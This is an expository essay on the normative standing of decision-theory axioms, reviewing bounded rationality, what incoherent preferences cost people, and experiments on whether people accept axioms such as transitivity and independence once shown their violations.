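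While this dispute continues, an adviser can lay out the tickets, ask about regret and warn cautious clients that they may end up paying to avoid free information. But if a client still wants A and D after hearing all this, the adviser cannot say whether the client is choosing well without taking Savage's side or Allais's.

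## The view that coherence is the wrong test, and what incoherence costs

Savage and Allais disagreed about which rules a rational person's preferences should obey, but both judged rationality by how those preferences fit together. Herbert Simon thought that this left out half of the matter. Real people have limited time, information, memory and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon's term "bounded rationality" now covers any model of effective behaviour that weakens or rejects the perfect rationality of "economic man". He compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the environment as the other, because studying only one of them cannot explain the behaviour.

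The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has proposed ecological rationality as a rival standard to coherence. By this standard, a way of choosing is rational to the extent that it succeeds in the environment where someone uses it, whether or not it produces consistent choices.

### Good enough, and the best single reason

Simon's best-known example is satisficing, or stopping at the first good-enough option. Suppose a woman is selling a car. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10,000, and each one costs her $200 in time and advertising. If she accepts the first offer of at least $7,000, she gets $8,500 on average after about 3.3 offers, and keeps about $7,800. If she collects 20 offers and takes the best, she gets about $9,500 but spends $4,000 on the search, so she keeps about $5,500.

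The ideal threshold is 80, which leaves her with 80 on average. To calculate it, she would need to know the spread of offers and the cost of waiting. Simon's seller knows neither, so she starts with an aspiration, lowers it if the offers disappoint her and raises it if good ones come easily. With these numbers, a threshold of 70 loses her less than 2 on average.

Her choices can look incoherent even though she follows the same rule each time. If an offer of 75 comes before one of 90, she takes the 75, and if the 90 comes first, she takes the 90. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) make the general point that inconsistent behaviour can come from a strategy that a person applies with perfect consistency.

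Gigerenzer's group has studied a fast rule called take-the-best, for judging which of two options will turn out better. The chooser looks at the most reliable clue first. If it favours one option, she picks that option and ignores everything else. If it doesn't, she goes on to the next clue. Suppose the options are two investment funds and the clues, in order, are low fees, wide diversification and good past returns. Fund X has only low fees and fund Y has only the other two, so she picks X.

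A more thorough investor might give the clues weights of 4, 2 and 1 and add them up. She would also pick X, by 4 to 3, because the two lesser clues together cannot outweigh the first. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, she would pick Y, by 5 to 4. The shortcut does well when importance falls steeply from one clue to the next. It also agrees with weighting and adding when one option is at least as good on every clue, or when its running total of clues, counted from the most important down, never falls behind the other's. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which at least one of these conditions held in 90 to 97 per cent of comparisons. When people have to estimate the weights from a small sample, the shortcut often predicts better because there is less to estimate, and so less risk of mistaking chance patterns in the sample for real ones.

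Keeney and Raiffa had called such rules "naively simple". The figures are good evidence against that criticism, although they also show that the shortcut usually works because it leads to the same choice as the fuller method.

Rules of this family can produce circular preferences. Suppose an investor picks the fund with the higher expected return, unless the returns are within one percentage point of each other, when she picks the safer fund. Fund A returns 5.0 per cent, B 5.8 and C 6.6, and A is the safest and C the riskiest. She picks A over B and B over C, but C over A. The preferences of the job candidate in the 1955 money pump were also circular.

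James March, who wrote with Simon about organisations, had a more basic doubt. In 1978 he pointed out that a choice rests on two guesses, one about what will happen and one about what the chooser will want when it does. Decision theorists had worked hard on the first and mostly taken the second for granted. But goals are often vague, and people change them as they act. Parents send a child to music lessons she doesn't want because she may come to want them, and March thought adults should sometimes do the same with themselves, treating their goals as hypotheses to try out. Bell and colleagues also doubted that clients arrive with a full set of preferences, but their analyst builds one within a few sessions. On March's view, an analyst who presses for consistent answers that quickly may settle a question the client needed years of experience to answer.

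### Agreement with oneself and with the world

Coherence is how well a person's judgements agree with one another, and correspondence is how well they agree with the world. Baron credits the distinction to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. If someone gives one competitor a 0.6 probability of winning and a rival 0.7, we can tell that she is incoherent without knowing who wins. But we need to know outcomes to check whether the things she considers 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time.

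Arkes and colleagues illustrate the gap between coherence and accuracy with beliefs about AIDS. One person assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the statement that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 per cent to the statement that it does. Another assigns 1 per cent and 99.9 per cent to the same statements, which is incoherent because the total is 100.9 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). The coherent denier scores 0.99² + 0.99² ≈ 1.96, close to the worst possible score of 2, while the incoherent believer scores 0.001² + 0.01² ≈ 0.0001. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a view like the denier's, and by one estimate its delay in providing treatment led to some 330,000 deaths.

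This would trouble few defenders of the axioms, because they never held that coherence is enough. Arkes and colleagues also make the stronger claim that good methods sometimes require incoherence. Their most striking example is from the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer. An animal in winter uses one unit of energy in each period and starves if its reserves run out. Patch A offers a 50 per cent chance of finding two units and has no predators. Patch B offers a 55 per cent chance and patch C a 75 per cent chance, both with the same tiny risk of death. Over a wide range of reserves, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

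The circle arises because the animal will face the same pair of patches again in the next period. At A it only breaks even on average. With C nearby, it can stay safely at A and move if its reserves run low. If the only alternative is B, where reserves recover slowly, it has to start refuelling much sooner. Feeding at A is therefore a different prospect when C is available than when B is. Every choice serves the single goal of survival, and the circle disappears under a fuller description, as it did for Maurice and his holidays. A fuller description also resolves the case of the economist Amartya Sen's dinner guest, who declines the last apple but would take one if there were two. Neither case shows that anyone gains by ranking fully described outcomes in a circle.

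Arkes and colleagues argue more convincingly that nobody could be fully coherent. A person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs, which make 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 pairs. Checking one pair a second for eight hours a day would take about 156 days, not the more than six years they calculate, and a computer could do it almost at once. But checking pairs would miss some conflicts. The three statements "it will rain or snow", "it won't rain" and "it won't snow" conflict, although any two of them are compatible. The number of groups that might conflict doubles with every added belief, so beyond a few dozen beliefs neither a person nor a computer could check them all.

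### Success by what measure?

Anyone who judges methods by their success has to say what counts as success. Baron notes that correspondence is mostly usable as a standard for judgements, such as which of two cities is larger. It is hard to apply to decisions because the right answer usually depends on the decision-maker's values.

In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2025) responds to critics who reject the theory as unrealistic. She argues that anyone who calls a decision good or bad has assumed a decision problem, with actions, possible states and payoffs, and that refusing to write it down only hides those assumptions. She criticizes many studies of AI-assisted decisions for judging the decisions without defining what people should have been aiming for. Hullman uses the ideal agent as a benchmark, an upper limit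 on how well anyone could do with the same information, and does not expect people to resemble it. If nobody can agree on a utility function, she would try several and compare the results.

Her example of a decision problem is whether to take an umbrella, and some invented numbers show how the benchmark works. Suppose that it rains on 30 per cent of days, that getting wet costs 10 points and that carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1. Without a forecast, the best policy is to carry it every day, at an average cost of 0.7. With a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time in either kind of weather, the best policy is to do what the forecast implies, at a cost of

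0.7 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.37.

The forecast is therefore worth 0.33 a day. Someone with an average cost of 0.5 gets about 60 per cent of that value, while someone who always follows the forecast gets all of it without calculating anything. But if the forecast is right only 80 per cent of the time, following it costs 0.74, which is worse than ignoring it.

Gigerenzer wants results like this, which show where a simple rule works and where it fails, and this one came from an expected utility calculation. Even the four steps that Arkes and colleagues recommend begin by identifying the person's goal. So Hullman's reply succeeds against anyone who wants to evaluate decisions without a standard. It is a weaker defence of coherence as a test of people, because the researcher who scores the umbrella carrier needs a consistent set of payoffs, but the carrier only needs a rule that scores well.

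Both sides still face two difficulties. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, stresses that Savage meant his axioms for "small worlds", where one can list every possible state and consequence in advance. Outside small worlds, a researcher can't calculate the benchmark and has to rely on a method's track record. And if March is right that people form their goals while choosing, neither a utility function nor Gigerenzer's first step has fixed goals to start from.

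### Looking for the losses

If coherence matters because incoherent people lose out, there should be people who have lost something. Arkes and colleagues looked for them and found 107 articles on intransitive preferences and money pumps, but no case in which anyone repeatedly exploited a real person through a cycle of three or more options.

They also examined preference reversals. In the classic case, one bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning 4 dollars and otherwise loses 1 dollar, and another offers an 11/36 chance of winning 16 dollars and otherwise loses 1.50. Both are worth about 3.85 dollars on average. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Suppose someone prices the first at 3 dollars and the second at 5. A trader can sell her the second bet for 5, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and buy that back for 3, leaving her 2 dollars poorer and with no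 bet.

Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In one experiment, reversals fell from a third of choices to fewer than 5 per cent after nine rounds with a trader. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing within three rounds. In the fourth, participants reversed as often as before but lost 39 per cent less each time.

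Arkes and colleagues conclude that incoherence either does little harm or is something people soon learn to avoid. That people learn to avoid it is a point in favour of coherence. The traders took money from people, who became more consistent because they saw the loss at once. When Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had people choose between such bets for real money with no trader to exploit them, reversals did not become rarer over six rounds. Most inconsistencies outside a laboratory are probably like that, since nobody shows people what they have lost.

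Searches for evidence that framing effects and other violations of coherence are costly found almost none, apart from some negotiation exercises in which framing could affect students' grades. An appeal to about 1,000 researchers produced ten studies. Arkes and colleagues thought one was worth a closer look, a study in which people placed hypothetical bets that broke the laws of probability. They caution that a lack of evidence of costs does not show that there are none. Many researchers had assumed the costs without measuring them.

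Arkes and colleagues also looked only at whether incoherent people harm themselves. In the same article, they report an experiment in which legal professionals and law students judged rape cases that turned on a DNA match. Among the professionals, 45 per cent found the defendant guilty when the evidence was given as conditional probabilities, but 32 per cent did when it was given as counts of people, such as how many in 100,000 would match by chance. Among the students, the figures were 55 and 33 per cent. Arkes and colleagues use this to argue that courts should present evidence in one consistent form. But the result is also a framing effect that seriously harms the defendant, not the person judging the case.

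Two further studies seem to show that incoherence does no harm, or even helps, but neither establishes this. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their probabilities had no correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. That is good evidence that coherence is no guide to truth. It is little evidence about harm, because the men's beliefs about the test did not explain whether they had taken it, and inconsistent beliefs can hardly damage a decision made on other grounds. The other study tested more than 800 people on 72 problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who obeyed them, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk. But average earnings are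 the right measure only for people who want nothing else, and someone who dislikes waiting may coherently take a smaller sum today.

Someone whose preferences expose them to a money pump loses money only if another person exploits them. That person has to know the victim's preferences, be able to offer every trade in the right order and find the profit worth the trouble, and the victim has to keep accepting. The job candidate of 1955 would lose 60 dollars to a dean who did this. If her chance of meeting one is 1 in 1,000, her expected loss is 6 cents, which is not worth an hour of reflection on her preferences. The expected loss would be larger for an agent that made thousands of trades a day with strangers.

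### Consistency, wealth and groceries

People can also lose through incoherence without anybody exploiting them, by making choices that work against each other. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, looked for signs of this in a representative panel of Dutch households. Each of 1,182 adults made 25 choices, each time dividing a budget between two accounts, X and Y, whose prices varied from choice to choice. Participants knew that a random draw would pay out one of the accounts, with equal chances.

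Suppose that a point in X costs 1 and a point in Y costs 2, and that she spends a budget of 100 on 20 points in X and 40 in Y. Later the prices are reversed, and she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y. Each time, she could have had her other selection for 80, so she seems to prefer each to the other. No utility function that rises with the number of points fits both choices. Her score on an index of consistency is 0.8, because her budgets would have to shrink by 20 per cent for the conflict to disappear. In this case she really does waste part of her budget, because in the first choice she could have taken 50 points in X and 25 in Y, and an even chance of 50 or 25 is a better gamble than an even chance of 20 or 40.

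The Dutch adults averaged 0.881. Richer, better educated and younger people scored higher. But a high score does not guarantee good choices. Someone who puts everything in account X every time is perfectly consistent, even though she often buys the more expensive of two accounts that are equally likely to pay out. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and the average fell to 0.733.

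They then compared the score of the person who managed each household's finances with the household's wealth. In their main sample of 517 households, an increase of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Also allowing for past income hardly changed the estimate. The version that Choi, Kariv and colleagues published in 2014 gives a range of 15 to 19 per cent.

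This is the best evidence that incoherence costs people money, but it is only a correlation. People who are careful with numbers may both choose more coherently in the experiment and build more wealth, without one causing the other. The main analysis also uses the logarithm of wealth, so it leaves out the 74 households whose wealth was negative. In a version that can include them, the link is of similar importance but less certain (p = 0.054).

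Choi and colleagues interpret their score as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. If they are right, people who are consistent in the experiment should be consistent elsewhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, using 24 months of their meat and vegetable purchases and an experiment in which each made 22 choices between two accounts. The average scores were almost identical, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop, but customers' scores in the two settings were almost uncorrelated. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result, including one that estimates how much money a trader could extract from each person.

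Scores were more strongly correlated within the experimental setting. Another 302 customers divided money between risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. In the shop, customers' scores in one pair of years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19 with their scores in another pair.

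Those last figures show that the score is very unreliable, so the zero does not rule out a modest link with the experiment. Supermarket scores also mix mistakes with changes of circumstance. A family that buys more meat for a winter festival, when meat happens to be expensive, may violate the axiom without being confused. Even so, the results count against reading the Dutch score as a measure of a general ability. Chen and colleagues found that consistency in the experiment depended on cognitive ability, practice and rules of thumb, and of these, cognitive ability may be the one associated with wealth.

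It is also hard to show that a particular inconsistent choice was bad for the person who made it. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner who had the person's aims and information but calculated perfectly would choose differently. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, they compared three ways of detecting such choices, using the common ratio effect as one of their cases. The first method, checking whether people had misunderstood the gambles, gave no evidence that the effect came from mistakes. The second looked for the same pattern in similar tasks without risk, where it would have to be an error, and did point to mistakes. But the pattern largely vanished from those tasks when people realised that they involved no risk. The third method, asking people how confident they were, implied that those who did not show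 the effect were making mistakes. So researchers can count violations of independence accurately without knowing whether any of them did harm.

### Moving part of the way

Since nobody can be fully coherent, it matters whether becoming a little less incoherent does any good. The philosophers De Bona and Staffel (2017) proved in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that it can do so for beliefs. Under a suitable measure of incoherence, some ways of reducing it make a person's probabilities more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

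Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7, a dry day 0.5 and heavy rain 0.6 is incoherent, because the first two should add up to 1. Her incoherence is measured by the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and the nearest coherent set, which is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. That gives 0.1² + 0.1² + 0 = 0.02. By the theorem, every step she takes in a straight line towards that set lowers her Brier score, whatever the weather turns out to be.

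| Probabilities of rain, dry day, heavy rain | Score if heavy rain | Score if light rain | Score if dry | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 (original) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 20 cents |
| 0.65, 0.45, 0.6 (halfway) | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.085 | 10 cents |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 (nearest coherent set) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.08 | none |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 (another repair) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 10 cents |

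The last column shows the most that a bookmaker could be certain of winning from her if they trade at most one ticket on each statement. Each ticket pays a dollar if its statement is true, and she trades at her own probabilities. At first he sells her a rain ticket for 70 cents and a dry ticket for 50, then pays back one dollar whatever the weather, so he wins 20 cents. When her probabilities are halfway to the nearest coherent set, he can be certain of winning only 10 cents. De Bona and Staffel have shown more generally that some route towards coherence both increases accuracy and reduces the sure loss.

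The bottom row shows what happens if she instead fixes the obvious inconsistency by lowering her probability for rain to 0.5. Her probabilities for rain and a dry day now add up to 1, but she gives heavy rain a higher probability than rain, which is a new inconsistency. By the same measure she is less incoherent than before, at about 0.007 instead of 0.02, and her sure loss has halved. Yet if it rains, her beliefs are less accurate than when she started, and they are less accurate on average if it rains on more than 60 per cent of such days.

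So the guarantee depends on the direction she moves. It also requires that the measure of incoherence match the measure of accuracy, and that the accuracy score have certain mathematical properties. The main one is that people with coherent probabilities should expect to score best by reporting them honestly. The Brier score has these properties. Her guaranteed gain is also small. It is at most her original incoherence, here 0.02, whereas finding out whether it will rain could improve her score by 0.5 or more. And to know the right direction, she has to find the nearest coherent set of probabilities, which is easy for three statements but more than anyone could do for 3,000.

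A smaller sure loss is also a doubtful measure of practical benefit. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that if someone's probabilities expose her to a sure loss, they guide her actions worse than they need to, but the size of the loss does not show how much worse. He proposes scoring practical value with the same kind of rule used to score accuracy. If the two rules are similar enough, some small step towards coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and practical value.

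These results concern beliefs at one moment, but people go on learning. Babic (2021) points out in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that someone who updates by Bayes's rule can become more or less incoherent, depending on what she observes. A doctor might give probability 0.10 to a positive test, but 0.06 to "positive and ill" and 0.06 to "positive and healthy", which add up to 0.12. She gives 0.90 to a negative test, split evenly into 0.45 for "negative and ill" and 0.45 for "negative and healthy". If the test is negative, she divides by 0.90 and gets 0.5 for ill and 0.5 for healthy, which is coherent. If it is positive, she divides by 0.10 and gets 0.6 for each, which add up to 1.2, so the same rule has increased her error from 0.02 to 0.2.

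## Whether people accept the axioms when shown their violations

Most incoherence seems to do people little harm, so an adviser needs another reason to correct it. The best would be that the client wants it corrected. If people call it a mistake when they see that they have broken an axiom, an adviser who holds them to the axiom is helping them pursue their own aims, and the axiom remains a valid norm however often they break it. But if they understand the axiom and still stand by their choices, the adviser is imposing a standard on them. Savage disowned his choices while Allais stood by his, and Gilboa's test would leave that decision to each person. Since the 1960s, experimenters have asked business executives, students and paid online volunteers whether they stand by choices that break the axioms.

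### Arguments from both sides

In an experiment published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make some choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, and then discuss the principles freely for about half an hour. When he let them revise their choices, most agreed with the principles, either from the start or after the discussion. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) notes that later researchers worried that an experimenter could unintentionally sway people in such a discussion. The executives could probably also guess which answers a decision theorist would prefer.

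In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of discussion. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais gambles with imaginary prizes. Those who violated the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for obeying it, those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it, and everyone chose again. Violations were still the most common response. In a second experiment, people read and rated both arguments, making their choices after reading but before rating. They rated the argument against the axiom more highly, yet most obeyed the axiom in the Allais problem. People can find an argument persuasive without acting on it, so an experimenter who measures only one may misjudge the other.

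The earlier study is weak evidence because it had only 29 participants, who chose between imaginary prizes. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, credit Humphrey and Kruse (2024) with confirming its result by modern standards. In the 2024 study, 147 people chose for real money. Before reading any arguments, 87 obeyed the sure-thing principle and 60 broke it, and the violations did not clearly favour the Allais pair. After reading the case against their own choices, 86 obeyed it and 61 broke it.

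The number of people who violated the principle barely changed, from 60 to 61, but many individuals switched. Of the 60 who had violated it, 32 now obeyed it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 now violated it, 31 of them by choosing the Allais pair. By the end, 50 of the 61 violations were Allais pairs.

Allais's and Savage's arguments were about equally persuasive, although Humphrey and Kruse concluded that Allais's was more so, because 31 people switched from obeying the axiom to choosing the Allais pair and only 16 switched the other way. Many more people had read Allais's argument. It persuaded 36 per cent of its readers, while Savage's persuaded 53 per cent. But half of the people Savage's argument persuaded had started with the opposite of the Allais pair, which nobody defends, so they were easier to persuade. Among people who had started with the Allais pair, his argument persuaded between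 38 and 48 per cent.

If a considered judgement is one that survives the best argument against it, 54 people held a considered judgement in favour of Savage and 17 in favour of Allais. Most of the other 76 changed sides after reading one argument, which suggests they had no settled view for an adviser to respect or correct.

### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, suspected that people might change their choices out of embarrassment when an expert explains an axiom they have just broken, so they asked about the axioms first. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw a series of rules as diagrams, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries that paid between 0 and 30 dollars. For each rule, subjects decided whether to have it determine their choices or to choose for themselves.

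Suppose a participant accepted transitivity and that rule later determined her pay. If she chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her, and she would play A for money. If she had declined the rule, she would have chosen between A and C herself. People usually dislike having their choices made for them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck regard this as a demanding test of whether someone approves of a rule.

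Six of the rules were axioms. Besides transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance, they were:

- Irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are available.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing it with another shared part does not change which one she prefers. The Allais pair breaks this rule.
- Consistency: someone who picks A over B picks A again when she faces the same choice.

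Another six were "control" rules, which reversed the conclusions of the axioms. Under the control for transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. A subject who accepted rules to please the experimenter or to save effort would accept these too. Six meaningless rules made the pairs of axioms and controls harder to spot.

The subjects then made 33 lottery choices, many borrowed from earlier studies because they tend to produce violations. Afterward, the computer showed each subject every case in which her choices conflicted with a rule she had accepted. The only explanation was that the rule implied a different choice. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and any of these decisions might determine her pay.

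About 85 per cent of subjects accepted each axiom, and about 10 per cent accepted each control rule. Subjects were no more likely to follow an axiom if they had accepted it. They broke accepted axioms 30 per cent of the time and declined ones 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows how subjects responded to conflicts between their choices and the rules they had accepted. Rows do not add up to 100 because a few subjects did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

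| Rule | Subjects who accepted it (%) | Number of conflicts | Changed the choice (%) | Dropped the rule (%) | Left the conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85 | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 83 | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Stochastic dominance | 90 | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
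| All six axioms | about 85 | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| All six controls | about 10 | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

When subjects revised their answers to make them consistent, they kept the axiom and changed their choices 79 per cent of the time, but did the same for a control rule only 36 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, though they warn against generalising from questions they had picked to produce violations.

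The conflicts that subjects left alone are harder to interpret, because some subjects were probably just tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, subjects left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people that tested only independence. Three quarters accepted the axiom and a quarter accepted its opposite. When people who had accepted the axiom broke it, they changed their choices 31 per cent of the time and dropped the axiom 24 per cent of the time. For the opposite rule, which was designed to be unattractive, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent, so people were no more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to fit its opposite.

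### One axiom at a time

The online result suggests that the average for all six axioms hides large differences between them. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) looked for these differences in the original laboratory data. The pooled figures give extra weight to people with many violations and to axioms with many questions. For example, dominance had four questions and branch independence had one. The original tests also treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people.

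Bayle and colleagues corrected for this and compared each axiom with its own control. As before, people preferred all six axioms to their opposites. But they were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues found no such effect for independence, dominance, branch independence or consistency.

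Some of these four null results are more informative than others. Subjects corrected 79 per cent of their violations of consistency, more than for any other axiom. The result was still null because only 5 per cent of subjects had accepted the control rule, its opposite, which left seven conflicts for comparison. Branch independence had only eight such conflicts. The result for independence is much firmer, because the online experiment had 216 conflicts with the control rule and showed no difference at all.

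The three researchers then tested irrelevant alternatives, one of the two axioms that passed, in a new online experiment with 451 Americans. Participants were again more willing to change their choices to follow the axiom than the control rule, but they left most of their violations uncorrected. On average, those who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the control rule. The same calculation for the axiom in the original laboratory data gives 71 per cent.

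Carelessness may explain part of the drop. In the new experiment, 78 per cent of people accepted the axiom and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent must have accepted both, although the two rules always conflict.

### A reason to break the rule

Benjamin and colleagues object to the 2022 experiment for a different reason. A simple rule looks sensible in a diagram, and the diagram does not show people why they might want to break it. The control rules do not solve this problem, because seeing an absurd rule does not give people a reason to reject a sensible one.

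Herweg and colleagues tried to restore the balance in an experiment at the University of Bonn. They dropped the control rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". Subjects reviewed all their choices under an axiom together, including the ones that had not broken it. Most importantly, many of the 237 subjects saw lotteries in a form that made it easy to imagine regretting a choice. One example, in euros, was:

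| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of 30 euros, but the first gives a 42 per cent chance of 9 euros and the second only 38 per cent, so the first dominates. But the last column shows that someone who picks the first has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing when the second would have given her 30 euros. When other researchers used the same lotteries with smaller prizes in 1992, 42 per cent of their subjects chose the dominated one.

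The Bonn subjects accepted the axioms less often, 61 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. Of the 948 cases (237 subjects and four axioms), 59 per cent involved no violation and 16 per cent fitted neither description. Of the remaining 25 per cent, 70 per cent were intentional violations and 30 per cent were mistakes. Dominance was the only axiom for which the two were about equally common.

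This method counts inaction unevenly. If a subject breaks the axiom and then leaves everything as it is, her violation counts as intentional if she had declined the assistant, but as unclear if she had accepted it. Inertia can therefore add to the intentional violations but never to the mistakes. In about 71 per cent of the intentional cases, the subject had declined the axiom from the start, either because she disagreed with it or perhaps because she wanted to make her own choices. Among subjects who had accepted the axiom at first, the intentional share was 13 per cent for dominance, 43 for transitivity, 45 for consistency and 63 for branch independence.

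A further 112 subjects saw the lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances. This version tested consistency by offering the same choice twice, and 27 per cent of subjects answered differently at least once. By the same method, 71 per cent of the clear cases counted as intentional. It is hard to believe that these people objected to the principle, because someone who hardly cares which of two gambles she gets can pick one now and the other later.

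In an earlier version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) used the same experiment to ask whether people who break the axioms would rather delegate their choices to someone who obeys them. A client who is thinking of hiring an analyst is in a similar position, but a client can turn down an analyst and still agree with the analyst's principles.

### The same investment in two forms

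Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, and showed them the same options in several forms without stating any axiom. One question might show a gamble in two stages, each with a 50 per cent chance, and another might show it in one stage, with the chances already multiplied to 25 per cent. If a student's answers differed, the computer showed her both questions and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. This let the researchers break independence into six simpler principles, each requiring the same answer to two forms of a question.

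Among the 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistent answers fell from 22 per cent of the possible cases to 8 per cent by the end, and circular preferences fell from 38 per cent to 5 per cent. The students were not just changing answers whenever the computer asked them to reconsider, because they changed 46 per cent of the inconsistent answers but only 2 per cent of the answers that already agreed.

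Students violated one principle as often at the end as at the beginning, in 14 per cent of cases. Under this principle, an investor's choice at age 50 should not depend on whether they turned down a safe income at 35 to reach it. The Allais gambles have a similar feature, since someone who picks B and wins nothing has turned down a certain fortune. But the students did not become consistently more cautious or more daring after turning down the safe income, so a simple theory of regret or disappointment does not explain their answers.

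The reason students gave for revising an answer was, in 46 per cent of cases, that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38 per cent, that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The second reason sounds more like constructing a preference than correcting an error. Results from the second session also fit this interpretation. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, first answers in the two sessions agreed 72.5 per cent of the time and final answers 77.7 per cent. Reconsidering made the students much more consistent within a session, but only slightly more likely to want the same thing a few weeks later.

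### Disagreement, confusion or pressure

Pressure from the experimenter probably raises overall agreement with the axioms. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording ("in one question you chose … but in another …") hinted at an error. But Nielsen and Rehbeck presented all six axioms in the same way, and their subjects corrected 78 per cent of violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives and only 29 per cent of violations of dominance. Pressure could explain that difference only if subjects were also more confused about dominance, because they have to understand a hint before they can follow it.

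The figures for dominance are the best evidence that subjects were confused. Dominance was the most popular axiom, and even Allais accepted it. Yet subjects left 49 per cent of their dominance violations unchanged, about the same as the 47 per cent for independence. It is more likely that many of them could not see what was wrong than that they had considered dominance and rejected it as firmly as independence. When Herweg and colleagues listed the prizes in order, which made the better lottery obvious, none of their 112 subjects violated dominance.

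The three axioms whose violations people corrected least in the laboratory all involve mixtures of lotteries, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that these axioms are harder to follow. They also say that people violate independence because they reject it, which is a different explanation, since people cannot reject an axiom on its merits if they have not understood it. Benjamin and colleagues' results favour the first explanation, because students accepted most of independence once it was presented in simple parts.

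Confusion does not explain every violation. In 2017 Eli taught people three rules: the independence axiom, one based on Allais's argument, and one that favoured the opposite pattern. Among those who understood all three, the largest group still chose the Allais pair. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment included a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. People with low scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, while people with high scores did the two about equally often. If violations came only from confusion, the more reflective people should have been more willing to correct them.

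Transitivity is a much safer basis for advice. Students in the Cornell experiment removed most of their circular preferences, and subjects in Ohio corrected two thirds of theirs. The Bonn results are less favourable, but they depend heavily on people who had declined the rule from the start. An analyst who shows Mr Johnson that his preferences are circular can therefore expect him to want to fix them, but he may not know which one to change.

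When a client violates independence, the analyst cannot assume either that she has made a mistake or that she has a considered objection. He can check that she understands the axiom by asking her to apply it to a new pair of gambles, and then give her both Savage's argument and Allais's. If she still wants A and D a few weeks later, he has good reason to treat that as her view.

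## Whether decision analysis improves decisions

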